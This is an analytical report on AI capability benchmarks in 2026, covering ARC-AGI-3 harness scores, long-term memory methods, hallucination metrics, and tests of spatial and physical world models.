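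This approach needs a limit, or almost any software could count as part of the system. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so their results are hard to compare with Astra's. An open-source system from Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but its developers built it specifically for that contest.

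It is reasonable to count features that a system has for all its work, but not features that someone added for the test. OpenAI's memory features are the first kind, and the foundation expected in its launch paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning had. The adapted score is therefore the better guide to how far AI systems have come. The standard score is still better for comparing companies, because each company's memory features work differently and preserve private reasoning that outsiders can't read.

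Comparing a score from the standard harness with one from an adapted harness can mislead. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its common setup in July, in a dispute over whether it had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had. In September, a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the first figure came from the adapted harness and the second from the standard one. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

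### How models failed, and what changed

Before these improvements, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common kinds of failure in 160 recorded games by the two models.

The most frequent failure was identifying an effect without working out how to use it. In cd82, Opus had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move and had observed the paint key working by its sixth, but it never combined the two to copy the target.

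Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall, and wasted moves testing that theory.

Some successes were misleading too. Opus finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 moves, although it mistakenly treated a click as teleporting its character. The level could be completed despite this mistake. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. This is a good reason to give early levels little weight.

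Opus tended to settle on a theory too quickly and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but rarely committed to any of them. The harness may have caused some of this indecision, because it discarded the model's reasoning after every move. It is less likely to explain why Opus held on to a wrong theory.

Later models wrote much more precise descriptions of the games. Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans. In one of its notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. These notes amount to a world model, an internal representation of how an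 environment behaves that a system can use to predict and plan.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed this as a vindication of his long-standing argument that AI needs explicit, symbolic world models. He thinks the most important unknown is how robust the ability is, and expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 games can't settle how robust it is, because their rules are exact and never change by chance, which suits short symbolic notes unusually well.

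### The induction and adaptation points

The induction points are based on Raven's matrices, which resemble ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so a model that scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, far above GPT-5, would very likely beat GPT-5 on the matrices too. But half of the induction points depend on matrices shown as pictures, and language models usually receive ARC grids as numbers. The new results are therefore stronger evidence for the half that describes the matrices in words.

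The missing adaptation point is for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the rule changes without warning. ARC-AGI-3 requires a similar ability, since players have to drop wrong theories and learn new mechanics from one level to the next. The models that now complete nearly every game can evidently do this, so I expect today's best models would earn the point. However, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test exactly the same ability, because a new level is a clear sign that something may have changed, and the card test gives no such sign.

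### Why full marks do not establish AGI

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a person can learn, and ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small sample. Human testers' median attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes. A system could learn every game quickly and still be unable to learn a trade over several months, so the foundation's refusal to describe Astra as AGI is consistent with its definition.

Chollet has also proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This makes the benchmark series a continuing search for such tasks. As long as designers keep finding them, AI still lacks something that people have. If designers stop finding them, it is harder to conclude that AGI has arrived, because they may not have looked in the right places.

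ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. In September the foundation had also mentioned self-improvement as a possible subject. Most people rarely invent anything important, so a test of invention could easily become a test of exceptional ability. ARC-AGI-4 will need a baseline from ordinary people, as ARC-AGI-3 had, if it is still to measure how far AI systems are from human-level intelligence.

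## Long-term memory and factual recall

An ARC-AGI-3 game lasts a few minutes, so a model can keep what it learns about the game in its prompt until the end. Most jobs last much longer. Long-term memory storage, also called continual learning, is the ability to keep what one learns in one session and use it in later ones. Of the battery's ten domains, it is the only one in which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Developers now add software to their models that supplies much of this ability, and researchers disagree about whether that software should count.

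### What the storage tasks demand

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the domain's ten points among nine tasks. In each task, the system receives information in one session and has to use it in a new one, with external tools such as internet search turned off.

| Kind of memory | Task | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations | Linking sights, sounds and words | 2 | Name a person from a face or voice introduced two days earlier |
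| Associations | Following preferences | 1 | Use the Oxford comma without a reminder, a week after the request |
| Associations | Following procedures | 1 | Clean a dataset by a method taught a week earlier |
| Meaning | Stories | 1 | Explain the characters' motives in a new 3,000-word story |
| Meaning | Films | 1 | Explain the characters' motives in a film |
| Meaning | Events | 1 | State whether the user mentioned one subject before or after another |
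| Exact recall | Short sequences | 1 | Repeat a phone number, a limerick or a three-step proof |
| Exact recall | Sets | 1 | List 10 to 20 words seen earlier |
| Exact recall | Designs | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram |

The delay is usually "48 hours' worth of experiences", and for some tasks a week's worth. A model takes in nothing new while idle, so a tester has to fill the delay with other material that could crowd out or confuse the memory.

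Some of the pass marks are high. For the word list, the system must recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of its answers must be from the list. For a 20-word list, that means recalling at least 18 words and adding no more than two wrong ones. Most people would probably struggle to do this two days after seeing the list once, and the paper gives no human baseline for the task.

Other tasks are easy for people. In one, a user mentions that their weight has gone from 155 to 160 pounds. When the user asks for a body mass index calculation a week later, the system should use the new weight.

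### Why a model with fixed weights scores zero

A language model's reply depends on its weights (the numbers set during training) and the text in its prompt. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes current models as "frozen" after training, so that each new session starts afresh. Khoja also helped write the battery.

Suppose a user gives a model a ten-digit phone number on Monday and asks for it in a new session on Wednesday. The number is not in Wednesday's prompt, and the model's weights have not changed since before Monday. The model's chance of giving the right number is therefore the same as if Monday's session had never happened, which is one in ten billion for a random number.

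A system that carries no information from one session to the next cannot pass tasks that test long-term storage, however well it reasons. GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and reasoning, but the two models got the same score for storage because neither kept information between sessions.

### Carrying information forward as text

The simplest way to give a model long-term memory is to use a long context window. Software saves the record of earlier sessions and puts it at the start of the next prompt. If the record fits in the window, the model has every word of it, including details that seemed unimportant at the time.

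Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A transcript of two days of continuous speech would fit, since 150 words a minute for 32 waking hours comes to 288,000 words, or roughly 380,000 tokens. A transcript of a whole week would be too long, at about 1.3 million tokens, and video takes up far more space than a transcript.

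The model also has to process the record for every request. At Carbon's standard price of $4 per million input tokens, each question about a full window would cost $4. Google charges 95% less for text it has already processed and cached, so a hundred questions in a row would cost about $24 instead of $400. Computation grows faster than the text because, in the standard design, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A record ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

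Notes take much less computation. The model writes what it expects to need in a file, and the software loads the file at the start of the next session. A page of notes can replace hours of conversation, but the model has to choose what to write before it knows what the next session will require, and anything it leaves out is lost. Mistakes also persist. If the model writes down the wrong deadline for a project, every later session will start from the wrong date.

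Retrieval avoids some of these problems by keeping the original text outside the prompt and searching it when needed. A typical system works as follows:

1. The software cuts past conversations and documents into short passages.
2. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. When a request arrives, the software turns it into a vector q and compares it with the vector d of each passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is highest when they point in the same direction.
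4. The software copies the closest few passages into the prompt, and the model answers with their help.

A searchable memory store can hold years of conversation while the prompt stays short, but the model receives only the passages that the search finds. A request for an office address closely resembles the passage that contains the address, but a request to write an email to a colleague does not resemble "always use the Oxford comma", so a similarity search could easily miss that preference. Similarity also does not show which of two facts is current. A question about body mass index is equally similar to the passages giving the user's old and new weights, so the system needs some way to replace or date its memories.

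Developers deal with these problems in different ways. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), a paper that presents its own memory system, compares such systems by how they build memories from conversations, organise and search those memories, and limit the cost.

### Changing the weights

The remaining approach changes the model itself. The system turns new experiences into training examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's error on them. In the next session, the model can use what it learned without a reminder in the prompt.

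Adjusting every weight for every user would be very expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory might instead be a small module, such as a LoRA adapter, that keeps adjusting as the system gains experience. An adapter leaves the original table of weights W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A company could store a separate adapter for each customer, although it would still have to pay for the training.

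New learning can also damage old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A very simple model shows why. Suppose the model's answer to a question x is w · x, where w is its list of weights, and it is wrong by an amount e on a new question x₂. Training adds ηex₂ to the weights, where η is the size of the step. This also changes the answer to an old question x₁, by

ηe(x₁ · x₂)

Correcting one answer changes the other unless the two questions have nothing in common, in which case x₁ · x₂ is zero. A large network has far more capacity to store facts separately, but the same trade-off exists.

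A model's weights store exact wording poorly, and nobody can delete a single memory from them the way they could delete a line from a file. A file is therefore better for something like a phone number. But changing the weights lets the model learn patterns that would be hard to write down.

### Whether looking things up counts as remembering

Long context windows and retrieval are the "capability contortions" that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. Notes are in the same category because they also return to the model as text in its prompt.

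They object to retrieval partly because of its cost, but they also argue that it hides two separate weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall facts from its training, and it has no memory of its own experiences that develops over time. People who see only the finished product could miss both and expect AGI too soon.

A system that remembers by external means arguably still remembers. A user who asks for an address from last month and receives the right one has little reason to care whether it came from a file or from the weights. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework likewise assesses what a system can keep track of, by whatever means. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of learning from experience, similarly leaves the choice of what to retain to each harness and evaluates the professional work that results.

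Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to this position than they may seem, since they would accept a memory module attached to a model. The dispute is about whether stored text can do what a change to the model would do, which depends on what the system has to learn. A file can hold an address, but it is less useful for what an editor learns after a year with the same author, when she can tell that a sentence sounds wrong but can't state the rule. The file could keep examples of the author's sentences, but the model would have to work out the pattern again each time it read them.

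The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support each side. GPT-6 Astra did far worse when it could carry forward only its own notes, so those notes left out a good deal. In the adapted harness, it reached almost full marks without any change to its weights. Better external memory can therefore recover most of what worse external memory loses, at least in games that last minutes.

The battery's rules prohibit external tools but do not say whether a memory feature built into a product counts as one. If a grader decided that it did, a product that kept a flawless record of every conversation would score zero. If the grader allowed a feature that stores only text, a system could attempt six of the ten points: preferences, procedures, stories, events, short sequences and sets. The other four mostly depend on faces, voices, films and drawings.

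External stores also change which tasks are difficult. A system that saves text to a file can easily repeat a limerick exactly after two days, which is hard for a person. But a system that finds memories by similarity search has difficulty following a colleague's preference without a reminder, which people do routinely. It is fair to give credit for a memory feature that a system uses in all its work, but points for exact recall would then show very little. Tasks that require the system to use a memory unprompted would be much better evidence.

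### Tests of memory across sessions

Recent benchmarks test more of this than the battery does. The table describes some of them, based on *Continual Learning Exam* and *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), which introduces the MERIT test.

| Test | Material | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Very long conversations over many sessions | Answer questions, summarise events and continue conversations that include images |
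| LongMemEval | Chat histories of about 115,000 tokens | Combine sessions, follow changing facts and decline to answer when the history lacks the evidence |
| BEAM | Conversations of up to 10 million tokens | Answer questions about them |
| HaluMem | The separate steps of a memory system | Extract, update and use memories without making things up |
| LongMemEval-V2 | Records of agents using websites | Answer questions about workflows, changes and recurring failures |
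| CL-bench | New rules and data supplied in the prompt | Learn the rules and apply them to expert-written tasks |
| MERIT | A simulated environment that changes | Take the right action using the latest information |
| Continual Learning Exam | Professional tasks | Reuse knowledge from experience to do the work |

Whether a test measures long-term memory depends on the length of its history. A LongMemEval history takes up less than an eighth of a 1-million-token window, so a current model can read all of it at once without a memory system. A BEAM conversation ten times the size of the model's window is too long for that. *When Does Memory Help?* also distinguishes these tests from long-context benchmarks such as RULER, which measure how well a model uses text already in its prompt, not whether the system around it can store the right information and find it later.

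Most of the older tests consist of questions, whereas MERIT checks what the system does. Suppose a user gives a delivery address, changes it several sessions later and then orders a replacement part. An assistant could give the right address when asked and still send the part to the old one. MERIT would reveal this mistake because the assistant is scored on the final state of the simulated environment. Testing actions is closer to the battery's example about body weight, and to the way people rely on memory at work.

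None of these tests measures the same thing as the battery's nine tasks, so their scores cannot be converted into storage points. CL-bench supplies the new knowledge in the prompt, so it tests learning within a session. GPT-5 scored zero on storage, and no storage score has been published for the models of December 2026.

A test of learning during deployment also needs a comparison with the same system without its memory. Otherwise a strong model could do well on later tasks because it was already good at them. *RPMem* (2026), a paper on storing memory in a model's parameters, includes this comparison. It also includes a second one, in which the model receives the correct memories directly. Together these show how much of the possible benefit a memory system provides:

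benefit = (score with memory − score without memory) / (score with correct memories − score without memory)

If a model scored 30% without memory, 80% with the correct memories and 60% with its own memory system, the system would provide 30 of the possible 50 points of improvement, or 60%. It would lose the other 20 points by storing or retrieving the wrong information, because the model can use the correct memories when it has them.

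### Whether released models learn from experience

*RPMem* trains a model to carry a memory in its parameters from one session to the next. It compares the method with reading the full history, retrieval, rolling summaries and ordinary training on the history. One of its tests, PrefEval, checks whether the model still follows a user's preference after 10, 70 or 300 further turns of conversation. The main comparison uses Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode turned off. Because Qwen3-8B is a small open model, the results provide little evidence of how well the method would work in the largest models.

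*RPMem* also mentions Metis-9B, a released model with a recurrent memory that carries information forward, and groups it with methods that store memory in parameters rather than text. So at least one small released model has something close to the missing ability.

It is less clear whether the leading commercial models are still frozen. Khoja and Hiscott described models that way in October 2025, but they also reported that the largest companies were already working on the problem. In August 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had suggested that a model might update its weights while working through a long context. It has not been confirmed whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini now does anything like this.

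Companies release retrained versions of their models every few months with information about more recent events, but this is different from a model learning while it is in use. A new version can't recall a particular user's conversation from last Tuesday unless some other part of the system supplies it.

### Recalling facts from training

The battery treats the retrieval of existing knowledge as a separate domain, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored 4 out of 10. Both models earned all four points on fluency tasks, which are worth six points in total. For example, the system has one minute to list uses for a pencil or words that rhyme with "tone", and must do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult. GPT-4 could not handle images, so its points must have come from the four text-only tasks. GPT-5 probably missed the same two tasks, naming objects in a slideshow and sketching.

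Neither model earned any of the other four points, which are for avoiding hallucinations, the made-up statements that models present as facts. One sample question is about the strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and the right response is that he never fought one. The pass mark is a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of specific factual questions, without search tools. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions. They found that Anthropic's models hallucinated far less often, but still more often than people.

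An ordinary quiz score doesn't distinguish a model that admits it doesn't know an answer from a model that invents one, because wrong answers and blanks both earn no points. Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. One says it doesn't know the rest, and the other makes up 50 answers. Both score 50% if all the made-up answers are wrong, and the second model scores higher if any happen to be right.

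A better test lets the model decline to answer and counts that separately from a false answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. A correct answer adds a point, a false one subtracts a point and declining leaves the score unchanged. The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model that answered half the questions correctly and declined the rest would score 50, while one that made up false answers to the rest would score 0. Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

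### What a hallucination rate of 59% counts

The net score combines knowledge with honesty about its limits. To look at the second part alone, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = false answers / (false answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The formula excludes correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%, which means the model gave a false answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. It declined or gave a partial answer to the rest of those questions, so the share of all its answers that were false is a different figure.

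In October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures make the difference between the models look larger than it would seem to a user, who also sees the correct answers. The published scores are enough to work out the rest. If c is the percentage of correct answers, n is the net score and h is the hallucination rate as a fraction, then

n = c − h(100 − c), so c = (n + 100h) / (1 + h)

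Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which gives (48 + 50) / 1.5, or about 65% correct. The next table shows the same calculation for other models. All figures are rounded percentages, and those in every column except the last are shares of all questions.

| Model, 2026 | Correct | False | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 |
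| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 65 to 79 | 12 to 21 | 9 to 14 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57 |

Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy is given here as a range between Fable's and Opus's. Even at the top of that range, it gave false answers to about an eighth of the questions.

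The table also shows that a model can have a low rate without knowing much. Gemini 4 Argon almost never made anything up, but it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate in December, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score of any model, 67, despite a rate of about 57%, because it knew much more.

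A model's rate can get worse when it learns more. Suppose it answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gives 30 false answers and declines 30. Its rate is 50%, because it gave false answers to 30 of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gives 30 false answers but declines only 10, so its rate rises to 75%. The share of a model's answers that are correct is more useful for deciding how far to trust it. Leaving partial answers aside, that share was about 96% for Gemini 4 Argon, 87% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 79% for Claude Opus 5.5.

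Comparisons over time also need care because the test has changed. On the older version, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' net scores. On this version, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59%. OpenAI's models improved greatly in one generation, but the rate has not fallen steadily since.

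Hallucination rates from different tests can differ even more. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra initially gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model that month. Either rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test questions and the formula used to calculate it.

Memorised test questions do not seem to explain the scores on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis compared results on its public and private questions for 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points. However, the test cannot distinguish guesses from falsehoods that a model learned from its training data. Asking the same question many times would help, since a guess is more likely to change between attempts.

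The best current models may already earn the four points that GPT-5 missed on the battery. Khoja and Hiscott counted GPT-5's hallucinations as a share of all questions. Counted the same way, Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is about 2%, well under the 5% pass mark. This is only an indication, because AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA use different questions. The other models in the table, including the two with the most factual knowledge, are less certain to pass.

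## Vision, hearing and models of the physical world

Vision, hearing, working memory and speed accounted for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 missed. It earned full marks for remembering text, so the six points it lost in working memory all involved pictures, video or sound. Models have become much better at interpreting images since 2025, but in 2026 they still failed some visual tasks that people find easy.

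In the vision domain, GPT-5 earned two of the four points for perception and two of the three for generating images and video, but none for visual reasoning or scanning. The sample visual reasoning tasks from Hendrycks and colleagues include finding the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube and choosing the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. Their sample scanning task is to find the way to the centre of a maze.

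The working memory tasks require the system to retain information and use it. For sound, the system hears two five-note tunes and decides whether they are the same. For vision, one question is whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. The battery tests working memory across the senses partly with the "dual n-back" test, in which the system follows a stream of images and sounds and reports when an image or sound matches an earlier one.

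### What a world model is and how to test for one

Several of these tasks require a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what is likely, plausible or impossible. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, follows the AI researcher Yann LeCun in treating such models as the basis of common sense. For example, a person who sees a cup sliding towards the edge of a table expects it to fall and would be astonished if it hung in the air.

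The world models GPT-6 Astra wrote for the ARC-AGI-3 games only had to describe small grids with exact rules, while a model of the physical world has to be built from images full of shadows, clutter and hidden objects.

Researchers cannot inspect a world model directly, so they test the predictions it should make possible. They can show a system a video and ask whether the events could really happen, or show it several views of a place and ask about something outside the current view. A system could do well on one test and badly on the other, because remembering where objects are does not require knowing how they move.

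### Keeping track of a space

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues at Apple, 2024) introduced the SPACE benchmark, which is based on classic experiments on people and animals. In its five tasks about whole environments, the system watches a video of a walk through a building or maze and then has to point to landmarks, estimate distances, choose the correct map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. In the last two tasks, a system that reaches the goal scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took. A system that walks 40 metres when the shortest route is 20 scores 50%, and one that never arrives scores zero.

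Ten other tasks concern objects and small arrangements. In the perspective-taking test, the system sees a picture of scattered objects and has to imagine standing at one of them. Suppose a book is to the right of a bat on the page, and an apple is directly above the bat. Someone standing at the bat and facing the book would have the apple on their left. A system that only uses positions on the page would wrongly place the apple straight ahead. In the water level test, the system has to choose the picture that correctly shows the water in a tilted container.

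The leading models of 2024 performed close to chance on mental rotation, perspective taking and key tasks involving whole environments, the last even when they were given a bird's-eye map instead of a ground-level view. Models have improved quickly since then. Khoja and Hiscott report that on a subset of SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. GPT-5, released 15 months after GPT-4o, closed about three-fifths of the gap between GPT-4o and people. Its score is now more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to how the models of December 2026 would perform.

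MindCube tests whether a system can combine a few photographs into a single layout. It has 21,154 questions about 3,268 images, according to *From Views to Worlds* (2026). For example, one photograph might show a chair from the south with a sofa behind it, and another might show the same chair from the west with a bookcase behind it. The system has to say what is to the right of the chair from the first camera's position. The answer is the bookcase, which does not appear in the first photograph.

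*SATURN* (2026) describes the benchmark's three types of question. "Rotation" questions test whether a system can build a consistent scene from a sequence of views. "Around" questions require it to imagine a new viewpoint. "Among" questions, like the one about the chair, use four views at right angles in which objects hide one another.

Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o but still below the human average. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports later results on MindCube-Tiny, a set of 1,050 questions that researchers commonly use for evaluation.

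| Model | Rotation | Around | Among | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 63.2% | 44.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 68.4% | 38.2% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.5% | 66.0% | 59.3% | 63.9% |

Scores vary widely by question type. GPT-5 answered nearly all the rotation questions correctly but less than 40% of the "among" questions, which make up more than half of the set. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it did better on the "among" questions, although it did worse on rotation.

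A specialised model, also called Spatial-TTT, did better than any of them, scoring 76.2%. It keeps adjusting some of its parameters as it processes a scene. Its score shows that the photographs contain enough information for a model to outperform the general ones, but it is not evidence of general intelligence, because its developers built it for spatial questions.

### Judging whether a video is possible

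Tests of physical understanding borrow a method from infant research called violation of expectation. Babies tend to look longer at surprising events, so psychologists can show them a possible and an impossible event and compare how long they look at each. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains how AI researchers adapted this method. Instead of looking time, they measure how badly a model predicted each part of a video.

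IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, applies the method to four principles that children learn early. Objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and cannot pass through one another. In one scene from Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way. The benchmark shows four versions of the scene:

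| | The ball continues straight | The ball changes direction |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |

A system that looked only at the ball's path or only for the brick would be right half the time. To do better, it has to connect the two. In many scenes, another object or camera movement hides the crucial moment, so the system also has to remember what it saw earlier.

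In 2025, the best general model that Bordes and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash. It judged 55.6% of the videos correctly, when guessing would get 50%. V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta built to predict what happens next, scored 57.5%. People scored 96.4%, but this was by majority vote among three people for each video, so one person would probably do a little worse. The models also had an advantage, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result.

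These scores are too old to describe current general models. The answers to the hardest part of the test are private, and developers can get a score for that part only through Meta's *Leaderboard*, which protects it from contamination.

A newer test suggests that models now detect some physical violations but miss many others. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench-U*, from an AI company, has 1,300 simulated videos, and in 600 of them an object breaks a physical law, for example by vanishing or hovering. The system must identify which law the object broke, which object it was and in which frames it happened. The headline score is a version of F1, which counts both missed violations and false alarms:

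F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses)

A model that found 60 of 100 violations and raised 40 false alarms would score 120/200, or 60%. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model before the summer of 2026, had the best result, at 60.1%. This is much better than scoring 60% on IntPhys 2, because a model that guessed would hardly ever name both the right object and the right frames. Models still failed in striking ways. When an object vanished in the middle of one scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as moving out of view.

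Numerical problems about the physical world are also hard for models. *TriPhysBench* (2026), published in November, requires models to combine what they see with knowledge of physics. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best average score of the six models tested, about 0.50 out of 1. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini on problems that depended on measurements, but worse on those that depended more on knowledge. The six did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

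### The dispute over how to learn physics from video

LeCun argues that today's language models will never acquire a good world model, however large they become. He led Meta's AI research for 12 years, then left to found AMI, a company that builds a different kind of system. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that AMI raised $1 billion in its first funding round. LeCun therefore has a financial interest in being right, as did the executives who announced AGI in September.

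His argument starts from the idea that the physical world is much less predictable than language. Language consists of a limited set of symbols, and a model can learn to predict the next one quite well. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, gives an example from LeCun's talk in Seoul in October. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but companies still have not built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent some 17 years watching the world and moving around in it. LeCun would probably accept this, since he also argues that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from text.

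Suppose a model watching a tree in the wind must predict every pixel of the next frame. If a leaf is equally likely to move to position 0 or position 10, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 5, where the leaf will never be. A model trained to minimize this error can waste effort on details that nobody could predict, and may produce a blur.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works as follows:

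1. An encoder, f, turns the frames seen so far into a list of numbers that represents them.
2. A predictor, p, uses that list to predict the representation of the missing or future frames.
3. The encoder processes the real frames, and training reduces the distance between the two representations, d(p(f(past)), f(future)).

The model's encoder can leave out the position of each leaf while keeping the position of a car, because the model never has to generate the next frame. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes this approach as learning which futures are compatible with the past instead of generating one of them.

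The method fails if the encoder gives every frame the same list of numbers, because the prediction is then always perfect and the model learns nothing. Developers have to add something to prevent this. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, adds a single term to the training objective that forces the representations to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics chip. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on much larger networks, with competitive results on simple control tasks.

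On 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. This supports the claim that size alone is not enough. It does not settle whether a model has to predict representations instead of pixels, because a language model predicts neither.

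A more direct test compares JEPA models with models that generate video. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three video generators that start with random noise and remove it step by step. They ran this process backwards on real test videos, recorded the generators' internal activity and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell possible events from impossible ones. On two older benchmarks, the probe reached 81% accuracy with the best generator's activity, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. It reached only 50% with the compressed video that the generators took as input, so the information about physics must have emerged inside the generators. Training to produce realistic video can evidently teach a model some physics without LeCun's architecture.

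The same generators still produce videos that break physical laws. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) found that visual realism was unrelated to physical accuracy in videos from earlier generators, although the generators got some test cases right. A model can contain information about what is physically possible and still fail to use it, which would make it a poor planner.

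The first V-JEPA did well on simple scenes but not on more complicated ones. Bordes and colleagues recorded a score of 98% for it on the original IntPhys, which looked like strong support for LeCun. On IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenes and hides objects for longer, the same model scored 54%.

Some of the trouble may come from how surprise is measured. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on simulations of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling. Only one of these outcomes was physically possible in each setup. On average, V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform, so the error depended on the ball's motion rather than on whether that motion was possible.

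Hristov and colleagues also trained a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's internal representations, a test that doesn't rely on the surprise measure. The probe classified about 58% of IntPhys 2 videos correctly, compared with 49% for VideoMAE 2, a model trained to fill in missing pixels. This is a small advantage for LeCun's approach, but the two models also differ in other ways that could explain it.

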